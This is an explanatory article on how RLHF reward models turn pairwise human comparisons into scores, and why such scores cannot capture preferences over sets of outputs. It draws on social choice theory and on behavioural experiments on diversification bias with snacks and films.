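# Pairwise human comparisons and preferences over sets of AI outputs in reward-model training

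## How comparisons of two outputs become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative AI model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, to produce what people want. Developers can seldom write down what makes an output good, so they show people pairs of outputs and record which one each person prefers. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any single output a numerical score. Then they adjust the generative model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

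AI outputs often come in sets, and people may care about the set as a whole. A designer who gets four pictures for one request may want them to differ, and a teacher who prints ten generated exercises on one worksheet may want them to cover the course. When a million users ask the same chatbot the same question, someone may care whether they all hear the same opinion. But the people who supplied the training data judged one output against another. How much their judgements can reveal about preferences over sets depends on how a comparison is turned into a score, and most of that process is simple enough to follow by hand.

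### One prompt, two outputs, one label

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The reward model's training data contain the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the annotator's reason, which may have been the name or the caution.

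Developers collect comparisons because most people can tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an ideal one. But as Lambert points out in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

Some developers ask annotators to rate how much better one output is than the other. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in early work. Anthropic still reduced those ratings to a win or loss before training its reward model. If annotators can declare a tie, developers need a rule for handling it. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), one team gave each output half a win.

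Annotators can also rank several outputs at once, and developers then usually break the ranking into pairs. The best-documented case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in Ouyang and colleagues (2022), *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. OpenAI used rankings to collect comparisons faster. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step prevented this.

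An InstructGPT contractor could see nine outputs at once but ranked them, which is a different task from judging them as a group. For example, a reader's ranking of nine poems doesn't show which three belong together in an anthology.

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and that many newer teams use feedback from AI models instead. The published recipes may therefore differ in detail from what the large laboratories now do.

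### From labels to scores

Annotators disagree. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rule that the better output always wins would contradict a good part of the data, so the standard approach models the chance of winning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, that chance depends only on the difference between two scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of outputs A and B to the same prompt. Then

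P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty.

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For every comparison the developers compute

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

and adjust the reward model to bring the average down. The loss is close to zero when the winner already scores far above the loser, and it grows when the scores have the pair in the wrong order.

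Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, and 60 prefer A. If the gap r(A) − r(B) is zero, the average loss is 0.693. At a gap of 1 it is 0.713, which is worse, because the 40 people who chose B now count as bigger surprises. The minimum lies where the model's chance of an A win matches the observed share, σ(gap) = 0.6, and that gives

gap = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405,

with an average loss of 0.673. The score gap is thus the logarithm of the odds of winning. Scores of 0.405 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 10.405 and 10, since the formula contains only the difference. The zero point is a convention, and OpenAI set it so that answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

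Scores also let developers predict comparisons that nobody made. If B beats a third output C by the same 60 to 40, the gap between A and C is 0.811, and the model implies that about 69 of 100 annotators would prefer A to C. This prediction may be wrong, because people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce that pattern. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, count the step from pairs to single scores among the approximations built into RLHF, for the related reason that it discards relational information.

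In practice r is a neural network. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach one that produces a single number. The network learns from tens of thousands of comparisons and can then score outputs that no annotator has seen. Its input is one prompt and one output, without the other outputs the same person will receive, so its score cannot account for people's preferences about combinations of outputs.

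A gap of 0.405 also fits two different populations. Every annotator might be torn and pick A six times in ten, or 60 of 100 annotators might firmly prefer A while the other 40 firmly prefer B. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgement. When the conflicts are real, fitting one score becomes a kind of election. The paper shows that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda scores, which are named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. An output's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

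For example, suppose 55 annotators rank A above B above C, and 45 rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so it wins 55% of its comparisons on average. B wins only 45% of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 72.5%. If all pairs come up equally often, B gets the highest reward although a majority prefers A to B. That is arguably a sensible compromise if everyone must receive the same output. If a developer could give A to the 55 and B to the 45, everyone would get their favourite, but the single score doesn't show that this option exists.

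### From scores to a new model

The generating model, or policy, is a probability distribution: for each prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible output y. Developers start from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood after imitating human-written answers, and look for a new policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy).

Expected reward is the average score of the outputs that the new policy produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same outputs, and it equals zero when the two policies are identical. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only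 on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training moves the model toward these probabilities but only approximates them.

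In the 60–40 case, suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, equally often. At β = 1, the factor in A's favour is exp(0.405) = 1.5, so the new policy produces A 60% of the time, matching the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4.05), about 58, and the new policy produces A more than 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn about this amplification, in which small errors in the scores cause large shifts in behaviour. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.) The labels provide no basis for preferring one β over another, so the developers choose it.

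The reward term is an average over single outputs. If the policy produces four outputs for one person, their scores add up, regardless of how the outputs look together.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution to express an output's reward as β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that cancels in every comparison. Developers put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

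### Three ways to meet a set

A set here means several outputs for the same prompt, considered together, and it may include repeats. People encounter sets in at least three situations, each with different criteria for a good set.

Sometimes a person picks one output and discards the rest. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures for each request. Lambert reports that companies of this kind fine-tune their models using records of which pictures people selected. With four pictures to choose from, a user who wants one good picture loses little if the other three are poor, but gains little from having four that are nearly the same.

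At other times the person uses every output in the set. A teacher who asks for ten exercises hands out all ten, and a second exercise on fractions is worth less if the worksheet already has one. Such a set is a bundle, and its value may depend on which items appear together.

Many users may each receive one output, and perhaps nobody ever sees the whole set. If a thousand applicants ask one chatbot for a cover letter for the same job, each may rightly judge their own letter excellent. The recruiter who opens all thousand will object that they are so similar, a complaint no applicant would think of making. A preference over this set may belong to an outsider or to the users collectively, and asking each user about their own output will not reveal it.

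In a pairwise comparison, annotators see two outputs together but pick only one winner. The label "A beats B" doesn't show whether a person who will receive two outputs would rather have A and B or two copies of A. To learn that, someone would have to show annotators two whole sets and ask which is better.

Some InstructGPT prompts are a partial exception because they asked for several things in a single answer, such as five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. An annotator who compares two such lists can notice that one repeats itself, and the reward model scores each list as one output. The difficulty concerns outputs that the policy generates separately.

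### Joint, sequential and isolated choice

Psychologists and economists studied related questions about ordinary goods well before RLHF, and several of their terms apply here. Joint choice means choosing all the items of a set in one decision, as when a shopper buys a week's snacks on Monday. Read and Loewenstein (1995) call this simultaneous choice in *Diversification Bias*. Sequential choice means choosing the items one at a time, knowing the earlier choices. Isolated choice means making a single choice with no other choice in view.

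A choice is joint when someone makes several selections together, not merely when they see the options side by side. In the first hiring experiment in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020), every participant saw three candidates for each vacancy, which psychologists call joint evaluation. Some participants filled one vacancy and others filled five at once, and only those filling five made a joint choice. An annotator who compares two outputs is like a participant filling one vacancy. Chang and colleagues also stress that diversity is a property of groups, since no individual can be "diverse" alone, and the same is true of a single output.

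The remaining two terms describe how people think about their choices, regardless of how someone else has arranged them. *Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) defines broad bracketing as deciding by the consequences of all one's choices taken together. Narrow bracketing means evaluating each decision separately (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009, *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*).

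Read and colleagues review evidence that people often bracket narrowly, considering choices one at a time even when they could easily consider them all together. Showing someone a whole set of outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge it as a set. Most preference annotators never see a whole set. They may label hundreds of pairs in a week, but the pairs are typically for unrelated prompts, and the annotators can't know which other outputs will reach the same user.

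## A two-image example of what single comparisons leave out

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a software engineer" and gets image A, of a woman at a desk, and image B, of a man at a desk. Either would be a good answer by itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, use this prompt to argue that people may have no preference between two single images and still prefer one group of images to another. In their illustration, one group is balanced by race and gender and the other is mostly men. They make the same point with a request for a random digit, where there is no reason to prefer 3 to 5, but a generator that always produces 3 is broken.

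Two images, A and B, can form three pairs: {A,A}, {A,B} and {B,B}. A person who wants variety ranks the mixed pair above the other two. This ranking conflicts with additive set value, the assumption that a set is worth the sum of its items' scores.

### Why the mixed pair can't come first

Write s(A) and s(B) for the two scores. If the mixed pair is better than two copies of A, then

s(A) + s(B) > s(A) + s(A), so s(B) > s(A).

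If it is also better than two copies of B, then

s(A) + s(B) > s(B) + s(B), so s(A) > s(B).

The two inequalities can't both be true. Taking averages instead of sums only halves each side, and giving the first picture more weight than the second leaves the same two inequalities because the weights cancel. The mixed pair always scores between the other two, and can at best tie with them when the scores are equal.

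The contradiction remains even when people's choices are noisy. Suppose people compare whole pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the summed scores. The chance of choosing {A,B} over {A,A} is then σ(s(B) − s(A)), and the chance of choosing {A,B} over {B,B} is σ(s(A) − s(B)). These two chances always add up to 1. If 90% of people choose the mix in each comparison, the observed shares add up to 1.8, and the best-fitting additive scores predict 50% for both. A total well above 1 means that people have a preference for variety that additive scores can't represent.

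In theory, adding a bonus d whenever the two images differ fixes the formula. The mixed pair then ranks first if d is larger than the gap between the scores. But when an annotator compares A with B, each side has only one image, so d doesn't affect the choice and can't be estimated from any number of these comparisons.

### Three populations with the same labels

Imagine that developers make a large number of annotators choose between A and B, and the votes split evenly. The fitted score gap is zero. At least three different populations could have produced these votes:

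- **Indifferent:** nobody cares which image they get, or which pair.
- **Two camps:** half the people always want A, and half always want B.
- **Variety-seeking:** everyone is indifferent between single images but wants a mixed pair when using two together.

To compare {A,A} and {A,B}, we can assign an image a value of 1 for a person who wants it, 0 for a person who doesn't, and 0.5 for a person who is indifferent. Variety-seekers get a bonus of 0.5 when they use a mixed pair. These numbers are arbitrary, and averaging them assumes that one person's satisfaction is comparable with another's. Each pair's average value depends on how the images are used.

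| Population | Menu: each person keeps the image they like better | Bundle: each person uses both images | Many users: two people get one image each, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 0.5 | {A,A} 1; {A,B} 1 | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 0.5 |
| Two camps | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 1 | {A,A} 1; {A,B} 1 | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 0.5 |
| Variety-seeking | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 0.5 | {A,A} 1; {A,B} 1.5 | {A,A} 0.5; {A,B} 0.5 |

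In the many-users column, the figures for the two camps are for one user from each camp. A mixed menu doubles the value for this population because everyone finds their favourite. A mixed bundle leaves the average unchanged, but people who want A drop from 2 to 1 and people who want B rise from 0 to 1. When the images go to separate users, the mix helps only if the developer knows who wants which, and then the value is 1.

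The variety-seekers benefit when they use both images, for example on a careers page. The last column assumes that each of them cares only about the image they receive. If they also care about what everyone else sees, the bonus would apply in that column too, and it might matter most to someone outside the group who looks at all the images together.

Better annotation could separate some of these cases. With a "tie" button, members of the two camps would still choose an image, while indifferent people and variety-seekers would mostly press the button. Asking each person the same question repeatedly would also identify the camps, since their members always give the same answer. But indifferent people and variety-seekers respond identically to every comparison of single images, so telling them apart requires asking about sets of images.

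That question also has to specify how people will use the set. Suppose annotators choose between {A,B} and {A,A} knowing they'll use both images. All the variety-seekers choose {A,B}, while the indifferent population splits evenly, as do the two camps taken together. If annotators will keep only one image, the people who want B choose {A,B}, and the people who want A have no preference, since both sets contain A. If the people who want A choose at random, {A,B} gets 75% of the two camps' votes.

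### What training does to the mix

Suppose a policy produces A with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected reward is

p × r(A) + (1 − p) × r(B) = r(B) + p × (r(A) − r(B)).

Expected reward changes linearly as p goes from 0 to 1, so a mixture can never earn more than both extremes. If A has the higher score, the best policy always produces A. If the scores are equal, a policy that only produces A earns as much as one that produces both.

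A taste for mixed pairs bends the line. If the policy draws two images independently, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected value of the pair becomes

2r(B) + 2p × (r(A) − r(B)) + 2p(1 − p) × d.

When d exceeds the gap in scores, this curve peaks at p = 1/2 + (r(A) − r(B))/(2d). If the scores are equal, the peak is at p = 1/2, an even mix. A 60–40 split in A's favour gives a gap of 0.405, so if d = 1, the best policy produces A about 70% of the time.

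The KL penalty in RLHF can preserve a mixture, but it pulls the policy toward the reference policy's mixture. When annotators split evenly, the reward doesn't change the balance between A and B. So if the reference policy draws men nine times out of ten, the trained policy will too, whichever of the three populations supplied the labels.

An uneven split has a much larger effect. In the earlier 60–40 example, which started from an even reference policy, the trained policy produced A 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98.3% at β = 0.1. If a user asks for four images, all four will be A about 13% of the time at β = 1 and about 93% at β = 0.1.

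A β of 0.1 is not unusual. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), who write λ for β, used it to train a model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and used 0.05 in another DPO run. They prove that as β approaches zero, the ideal DPO policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In a small simulation with three responses whose true shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, DPO with a tiny β converged on the first response alone.

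Chance can start this process even when nobody has a preference. If 100 annotators pick at random, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one of the two images will get at least 55 votes. At β = 0.1, a 55–45 split gives the winner 88% of the outputs. Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, which should average out some of this luck.

These percentages describe an exact optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it. They also depend on having labels that show how evenly people split. Hu and colleagues point out that some public datasets have just one label per pair, so the recorded winner has won 100% of its comparisons. In that case the exact DPO solution does not depend on the reference policy at any β, although early stopping and other limits on training preserve some of the reference policy's influence.

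Hu and colleagues propose a different training objective, which recovered the 60–30–10 shares in their simulation. It avoids the amplification but still uses comparisons of single responses. For the variety-seekers, a model trained this way could at best learn to produce A and B equally often. Two independent draws from the model would match half the time, but the variety-seekers wanted a mixed pair every time.

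### When a ranking of items settles a ranking of sets

Economists have written extensively about how to derive preferences over sets from preferences over objects. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) open their survey, *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by asking how someone who prefers x to y will rank {x}, {y} and {x,y}. This question is close to the one about images, and they find six defensible answers to it.

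| Ranking of the sets | One situation that supports it |
|---|---|
| {x} above {x,y} above {y} | Chance picks the item, and the person maximises expected utility |
| {x} above {x,y}, which ties with {y} | Chance picks, and the person looks only at the worst case |
| {x} tied with {x,y}, both above {y} | The person picks and cares only about the item they end up with |
| {x,y} above {x} above {y} | The person receives both items and welcomes both |
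| {x} above {y} above {x,y} | The person receives both items and would rather have neither |
| {x,y} above {x}, which ties with {y} | The person cares only about how much freedom of choice a set offers |

The survey mainly distinguishes sets from which a person ends up with only one item from sets whose items all arrive together, as in a bundle. In the first kind, either the person or chance selects the item. The person picks from a menu of drafts, while chance picks from the policy's possible outputs when a chatbot user gets one answer. The same preference for x over y therefore has different consequences in each situation, even apart from whether x and y go well together.

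These examples compare one item with two, so they mix the effect of variety with the effect of getting more. Comparing {A,A} with {A,B} holds the number of items fixed. For sets of equal size, a natural assumption is that preferences are *responsive*, meaning that replacing an item with a better one always improves the set. Under this assumption, item rankings determine many of the preferences between sets.

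Suppose someone ranks four items a, b, c, d, from best to worst. If their preferences are responsive, they must prefer {a,c} to {b,d}, because a beats b and c beats d. A lecture by Endriss (2020), *Set Preferences*, includes a question for students about {a,b,d} and {a,c,d}. Responsiveness determines that preference too, since the sets differ only in b and c. But it doesn't determine the choice between {a,d} and {b,c}. Someone who cares most about having their favourite will choose the first, someone who can't stand d will choose the second, and both have responsive preferences. This is the only one of the 15 possible comparisons between two-item sets that the ranking leaves open.

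In general, one set beats another of the same size if you can pair their items so that the first set's item is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. If no such pairing exists in either direction, the ranking of individual items doesn't determine which set the person prefers.

Adding up a reward model's numerical scores would still give an answer. But the size of the gap between two scores comes from win rates, so a tiny improvement that 95% of annotators notice produces a larger gap than a big improvement that only 60% of them want. A comparison such as {a,d} against {b,c} can depend on whether the gain from a outweighs the loss from d, and win rates may not be the right measure of either.

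A more basic difficulty with the two images is that a taste for variety isn't responsive. If A and B are equally good, someone with responsive preferences would be indifferent to swapping B for a second A, and if A is slightly better, they would prefer the swap. Someone who wants variety thinks the swap makes the pair worse. Item rankings can settle many set comparisons for people with responsive preferences, but they don't show which people have them.

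### Voting on one issue at a time

The same problem arises in referendums. Voters have non-separable preferences when what they want on one proposal depends on what happens to another. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that when some voters have such preferences, majority votes on separate issues can produce a combination of results that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other combination. Every voter may even rank that combination last.

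Three residents of a small town vote on a swimming pool, a library and a park. One wants only the pool and the library, another only the pool and the park, and the third only the library and the park. All three think that building everything would be the worst result, because it would bankrupt the town. If each votes for the two projects they want, every project passes two to one, and the town builds all three. Concern about cost is a plausible source of such preferences. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show how this concern makes preferences non-separable. Lacy and Niou also give a real example of the paradox from a vote held on the internet.

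Image generation can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose 60% of people prefer image A to image B when they get one picture, but everyone wants a mixture when they get four. A majority vote on each picture separately produces four copies of A. The analogy to referendums is imperfect because voters know what else is on the ballot and may have a whole package in mind, while annotators usually don't know what other outputs the user will get. Annotators may still accurately answer the question they were asked.

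Lacy and Niou consider several remedies, including votes on whole packages and sequential votes on one issue after another. They find that sequential voting prevents the worst outcomes. In the town, once the pool and the library have passed, all three residents would vote against the park. The equivalent for AI outputs would be to show annotators the images already in a set and ask which image to add next.

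Comparing whole sets is more direct, but the number of possible sets grows very quickly. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs for conventional comparison, but about 4.4 million sets of four if repeats are allowed, and nearly ten trillion pairs of those sets. Nobody could collect judgements on more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, so any practical method has to infer most set preferences from something else.

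### Asking language models to compare bundles

Developers could use a language model to make those inferences, and many already use AI feedback in place of human annotators. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether models identify cases where item rankings don't determine the answer. They gave each model one person's ranking of a list of items, typically 50, and asked which of two bundles that person preferred. Some comparisons had a definite answer under the matching rule. In the others, neither bundle matched or beat the other item by item, and the correct response was that the ranking didn't determine the preference.

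The four models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, all since overtaken by newer systems. With complete rankings and no ties, all four answered every determined comparison correctly. On the undetermined ones, GPT-5.2 was correct 17% of the time and the other three never were. With incomplete rankings or rankings with ties, no model got above 20% on the undetermined comparisons.

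When a comparison was undetermined, the models nearly always used a lexicographic rule, which picks the bundle with the best top item and compares the next-best items only to break a tie. If one bundle contains the items ranked 1st and 10th and the other contains those ranked 2nd and 3rd, the rule picks the first. For every model and type of ranking, at least 80% of the responses to undetermined comparisons followed this rule. Claude sometimes added up the ranks instead, which in this example would favour the second bundle because its total is lower (5 rather than 11).

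Few responses mentioned that the rule was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues gave credit to those that did, accuracy rose by at most 17 percentage points. The abstract format did not explain the failure, which persisted when the researchers rewrote the rankings as a description of someone's favourite dishes and asked about bundles such as sushi and tiramisu against burgers and jambalaya. GPT-5.2 never identified the answer as undetermined, and gpt-oss-120b did so 2% of the time. When the models could write code, they wrote the assumption into the program and got every undetermined comparison wrong.

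This scoring is strict, since a person asked the same question might reasonably take it as a request for a best guess. The test also involved no reward models or human judgements of sets, so it is only indirectly relevant to RLHF. It suggests that an AI judge may, without warning, supply a set preference that nobody expressed.

The dishes example also shows a problem with the "determined" comparisons. Someone may rank pizza first, sushi second and tiramisu third, and still prefer pizza followed by tiramisu to pizza followed by sushi. The matching rule counts that preference as wrong because it assumes the diner's preferences are responsive. A model could therefore score perfectly on those comparisons and still choose a meal the diner likes less.

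The lexicographic rule makes sense for a menu, where a person keeps the best item and the others hardly matter, but it is weaker when the person receives everything. In one variant, all four models always chose a bundle with a single highly ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked items, even when the other bundle held 20 or more.

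## Snacks and films chosen together or one at a time

People choosing snacks can behave much like the hypothetical variety-seekers in the two-image example. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, compared students who chose snacks for three days in advance with students who chose each day's snack that day. Both groups received one snack a day. According to Read and Loewenstein, who later repeated the experiment, 64% of Simonson's students who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day.

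Simonson attributed the extra variety partly to people's uncertainty about what they would want later and partly to a wish to keep the decision simple, since someone who takes three different snacks doesn't have to work out which one is best.

Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found a similar pattern in supermarket scanner records of yogurt purchases. People who bought more containers on one trip were more likely to include flavours they didn't usually buy, though they were also more likely to stay with their regular brands. But a shopper has a good reason to buy several flavours, because the family can then choose from the fridge each morning. *Choosing to Choose* (2018) describes this flexibility as a rational hedge against uncertain future tastes. In this report's terms, the yogurts form a menu. Participants in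 Simonson's study who chose their snacks together had already assigned each snack to a day, so they couldn't wait to decide which one to eat.

### Seven versions of the snack experiment

Read and Loewenstein ran their version with 378 undergraduates in economics and history classes that met weekly. The students chose from six snacks, including Snickers bars, tortilla chips and peanuts, and received one at each of three meetings. Two conditions copied Simonson's design, and the other five each changed part of the procedure. The table covers the 339 students with usable data.

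| Condition | Chose three different snacks | Average number of different snacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential choice | 3 of 41 | 1.61 |
| Sequential, with advance notice of all three choices and reminders of earlier ones | 8 of 50 | 1.66 |
| Sequential, after predicting the later choices | 15 of 48 | 1.94 |
| Joint choice | 25 of 56 | 2.27 |
| Joint, after tasting every snack | 22 of 48 | 2.29 |
| Joint, knowing that a taste of every snack would follow | 15 of 44 | 2.14 |
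| Joint, after imagining receiving all three snacks at once | 27 of 52 | 2.35 |

In the two standard conditions, 45% of joint choosers and 7% of sequential choosers picked three different snacks. That gap is smaller than Simonson's, but the average number of different snacks still differed by 0.66, or about 0.94 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a psychology experiment.

Read and Loewenstein assigned two or three whole classes to each condition but analysed the students as if they were independent. If classmates had similar tastes or copied each other, the statistical tests overstate the evidence. Still, every joint condition produced more variety than every sequential one.

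The extra conditions tested several sensible reasons joint choosers might have for picking a variety of snacks. If they were hedging against snacks they might turn out to dislike, tasting all six beforehand should have reduced the variety, but it didn't. Choosing variety also doesn't protect a student against passing moods, which tasting can't predict. If her mood each week is unrelated to the previous week's, her favourite is still her best guess for every week.

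Students might also have chosen variety to learn about unfamiliar snacks. Those who knew they were about to taste everything had little left to learn, yet chose only slightly less variety, and the difference was not statistically significant. Sequential choosers might have wanted variety too but lost track of what they had eaten, though reminding them made almost no difference.

Read and Loewenstein also doubted that variety saves effort. In two further experiments, people picked four candy bars faster when all four had to be identical than when they could take any four. This evidence is weaker, since removing most of the options speeds up most decisions.

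### Treating weeks as if they were minutes

Read and Loewenstein's own explanation has two parts. The first, which they call *time contraction*, is that people who choose several snacks at once treat occasions a week apart as if they were close together, and so overestimate how tired they will be of a snack.

The order of the snacks supports this explanation. A student who picks snack A twice and snack B once will put B in the middle if she expects to be tired of A after the first week. Among students who picked two kinds of snack, 65% of joint choosers and 28% of sequential choosers used the order A, B, A. The figure for sequential choosers is close to the one third expected if all three possible orders were equally likely.

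In another test, students who first imagined receiving all three snacks at once chose the most variety of any group. Read and Loewenstein had expected the exercise to make them notice how long a week is and choose less variety. The researchers suspected that the students had anchored on their answers to the imaginary case, which averaged 2.6 different snacks, so they tried a milder contrast.

They asked 122 graduate students to make hypothetical choices for three consecutive days and for three consecutive weeks. Students who answered about weeks first chose nearly the same variety for both, averaging 2.17 for weeks and 2.22 for days. Students who answered about days first averaged 2.32 for days but only 1.90 for weeks. The weeks-first group hardly changed its answers even though it also saw both questions, which is evidence against the idea that comparing the questions hinted to students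 that their answers should differ.

The result was less clear in an experiment with real snacks and 61 undergraduates. Students who had first considered days averaged 2.00 for weeks, and those who considered only weeks averaged 2.29. In a group this small, that difference could be chance. Time contraction probably explains some of the extra variety, but these experiments don't show how much.

### Two candy bars on Halloween

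The second part of the explanation is bracketing. People who choose several things together may treat them as a package and follow a rule of thumb that packages should be varied, whatever the timing. To test this, Read and Loewenstein needed people to make joint and separate choices at almost the same time.

In an experiment on Halloween 1993, two neighbouring houses offered trick-or-treaters Three Musketeers and Milky Way bars, which are similar in looks and content. All 13 children who chose two bars at one house took one of each, compared with 12 of the 25 (48%) who chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart. None had a chance to eat the first bar before choosing the second, so boredom can't explain the difference.

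If the 25 children had picked at random at each house, about half would have ended up with a mixed pair, close to the observed 48%. They may therefore have had no real preference between the bars, which would make them very like the variety-seekers in the image example. The 48% could also have come from some children taking their favourite twice and others deliberately switching at the second house.

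The experiment was small, and the assignment wasn't random. Read and Loewenstein assigned children to groups by the direction they were walking, then reversed the rule after about an hour because too few were coming from one direction. They told the children choosing both bars together to take "whichever two candy bars you like" and set out large stacks so that nobody would feel greedy taking two of the same. Even so, a child offered two bars and shown two kinds could easily assume that taking one of each is polite.

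The format of a joint choice may also matter. *The Offer Framing Effect* reports four experiments in which people sought more variety when they picked two single items than when they picked a ready-made bundle of two. FORRT's replication record for the paper lists one attempt, a failed one by Pfeifer and Schreiner in 2024. They found more variety with bundles, as O'Donnell and colleagues had in 2023. So annotators who compare ready-made sets may not show the same taste for variety as people who assemble their own.

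### Films for tonight and films for next week

Joint choice can also change which things people pick. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people make real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films and, in a second experiment, between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. They call an option a vice if it brings a small reward now and a large drawback later, and a virtue if it brings a small drawback now and a large reward later.

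They expected joint choosers to pick more virtues because people heavily discount anything that isn't immediate. Suppose a demanding film takes 4 units of effort to watch and gives you 6 units of satisfaction afterwards, and you count everything after today at half its value. Tonight the film is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so you skip it. If you choose for next week, both parts count at half, so the film is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and you put it on the list, but when the evening comes you would rather watch something else.

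They also expected people who chose all their items at once to mix virtues and vices more, for the same reason that the snack choosers mixed snacks. Both predictions held in both experiments.

The experiment changes the size of the set and the delay before viewing at the same time, so the increase in virtues may have little to do with considering films together. Someone who chooses several films at once is choosing most of them for later, and a person who chose just one film for next week might also pick something highbrow.

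Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the effect of delay outside the laboratory. They analysed four months of records from 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Customers kept a list of films they wanted, held three at a time and paid no late fees. Volunteers rated each film on whether it was more like something people feel they should watch, such as a documentary, or something they want to watch, such as an action film.

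Customers held "should" films longer than "want" films. Renting the "should" film first also raised the probability that they would return the two films in reverse order, but by only 1.3%, from a baseline of 12%. This effect is far smaller than the differences in the snack experiments.

Even when people make all their choices at once, how the period is divided can change how much they indulge. Read and Loewenstein describe an experiment they ran with Colin Camerer, in which people imagined a week-long conference and decided in advance how many rich bread puddings to order. They ordered 2.3 on average when the form listed the week as a whole, and 4 when it separated the weekdays from the weekend. People seem to allow themselves a certain number of treats per period, with little attention to its length.

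### Which choice is the mistaken one?

Read and Loewenstein named the extra variety in joint choice *diversification bias*, which implies that the joint choice is wrong. They use a thought experiment to show that separate and joint choices can't both be right. A woman prefers an orange to a candy bar, but she also prefers one of each to two oranges. If she starts with one of each and is led to think about the candy bar by itself, she will pay a little to swap it for an orange. If she then thinks about the two oranges as a pair, she will pay a little to swap back, which leaves her where she started after paying twice. Real people would remember the first trade and refuse the second. But the argument doesn't establish which preference she should give up, and she could avoid the loss by always thinking about the pair.

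The first evidence against joint choice is that some students later wanted less variety than they had chosen. At the second and third meetings, Read and Loewenstein asked joint choosers whether they would now prefer a different snack, although nobody was allowed to switch. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 wanted at least one change, and 31 of those 37 wanted less variety. Random changes of mind would have tended to increase variety, because six snacks were available. But the other 47 students were content with everything they had chosen.

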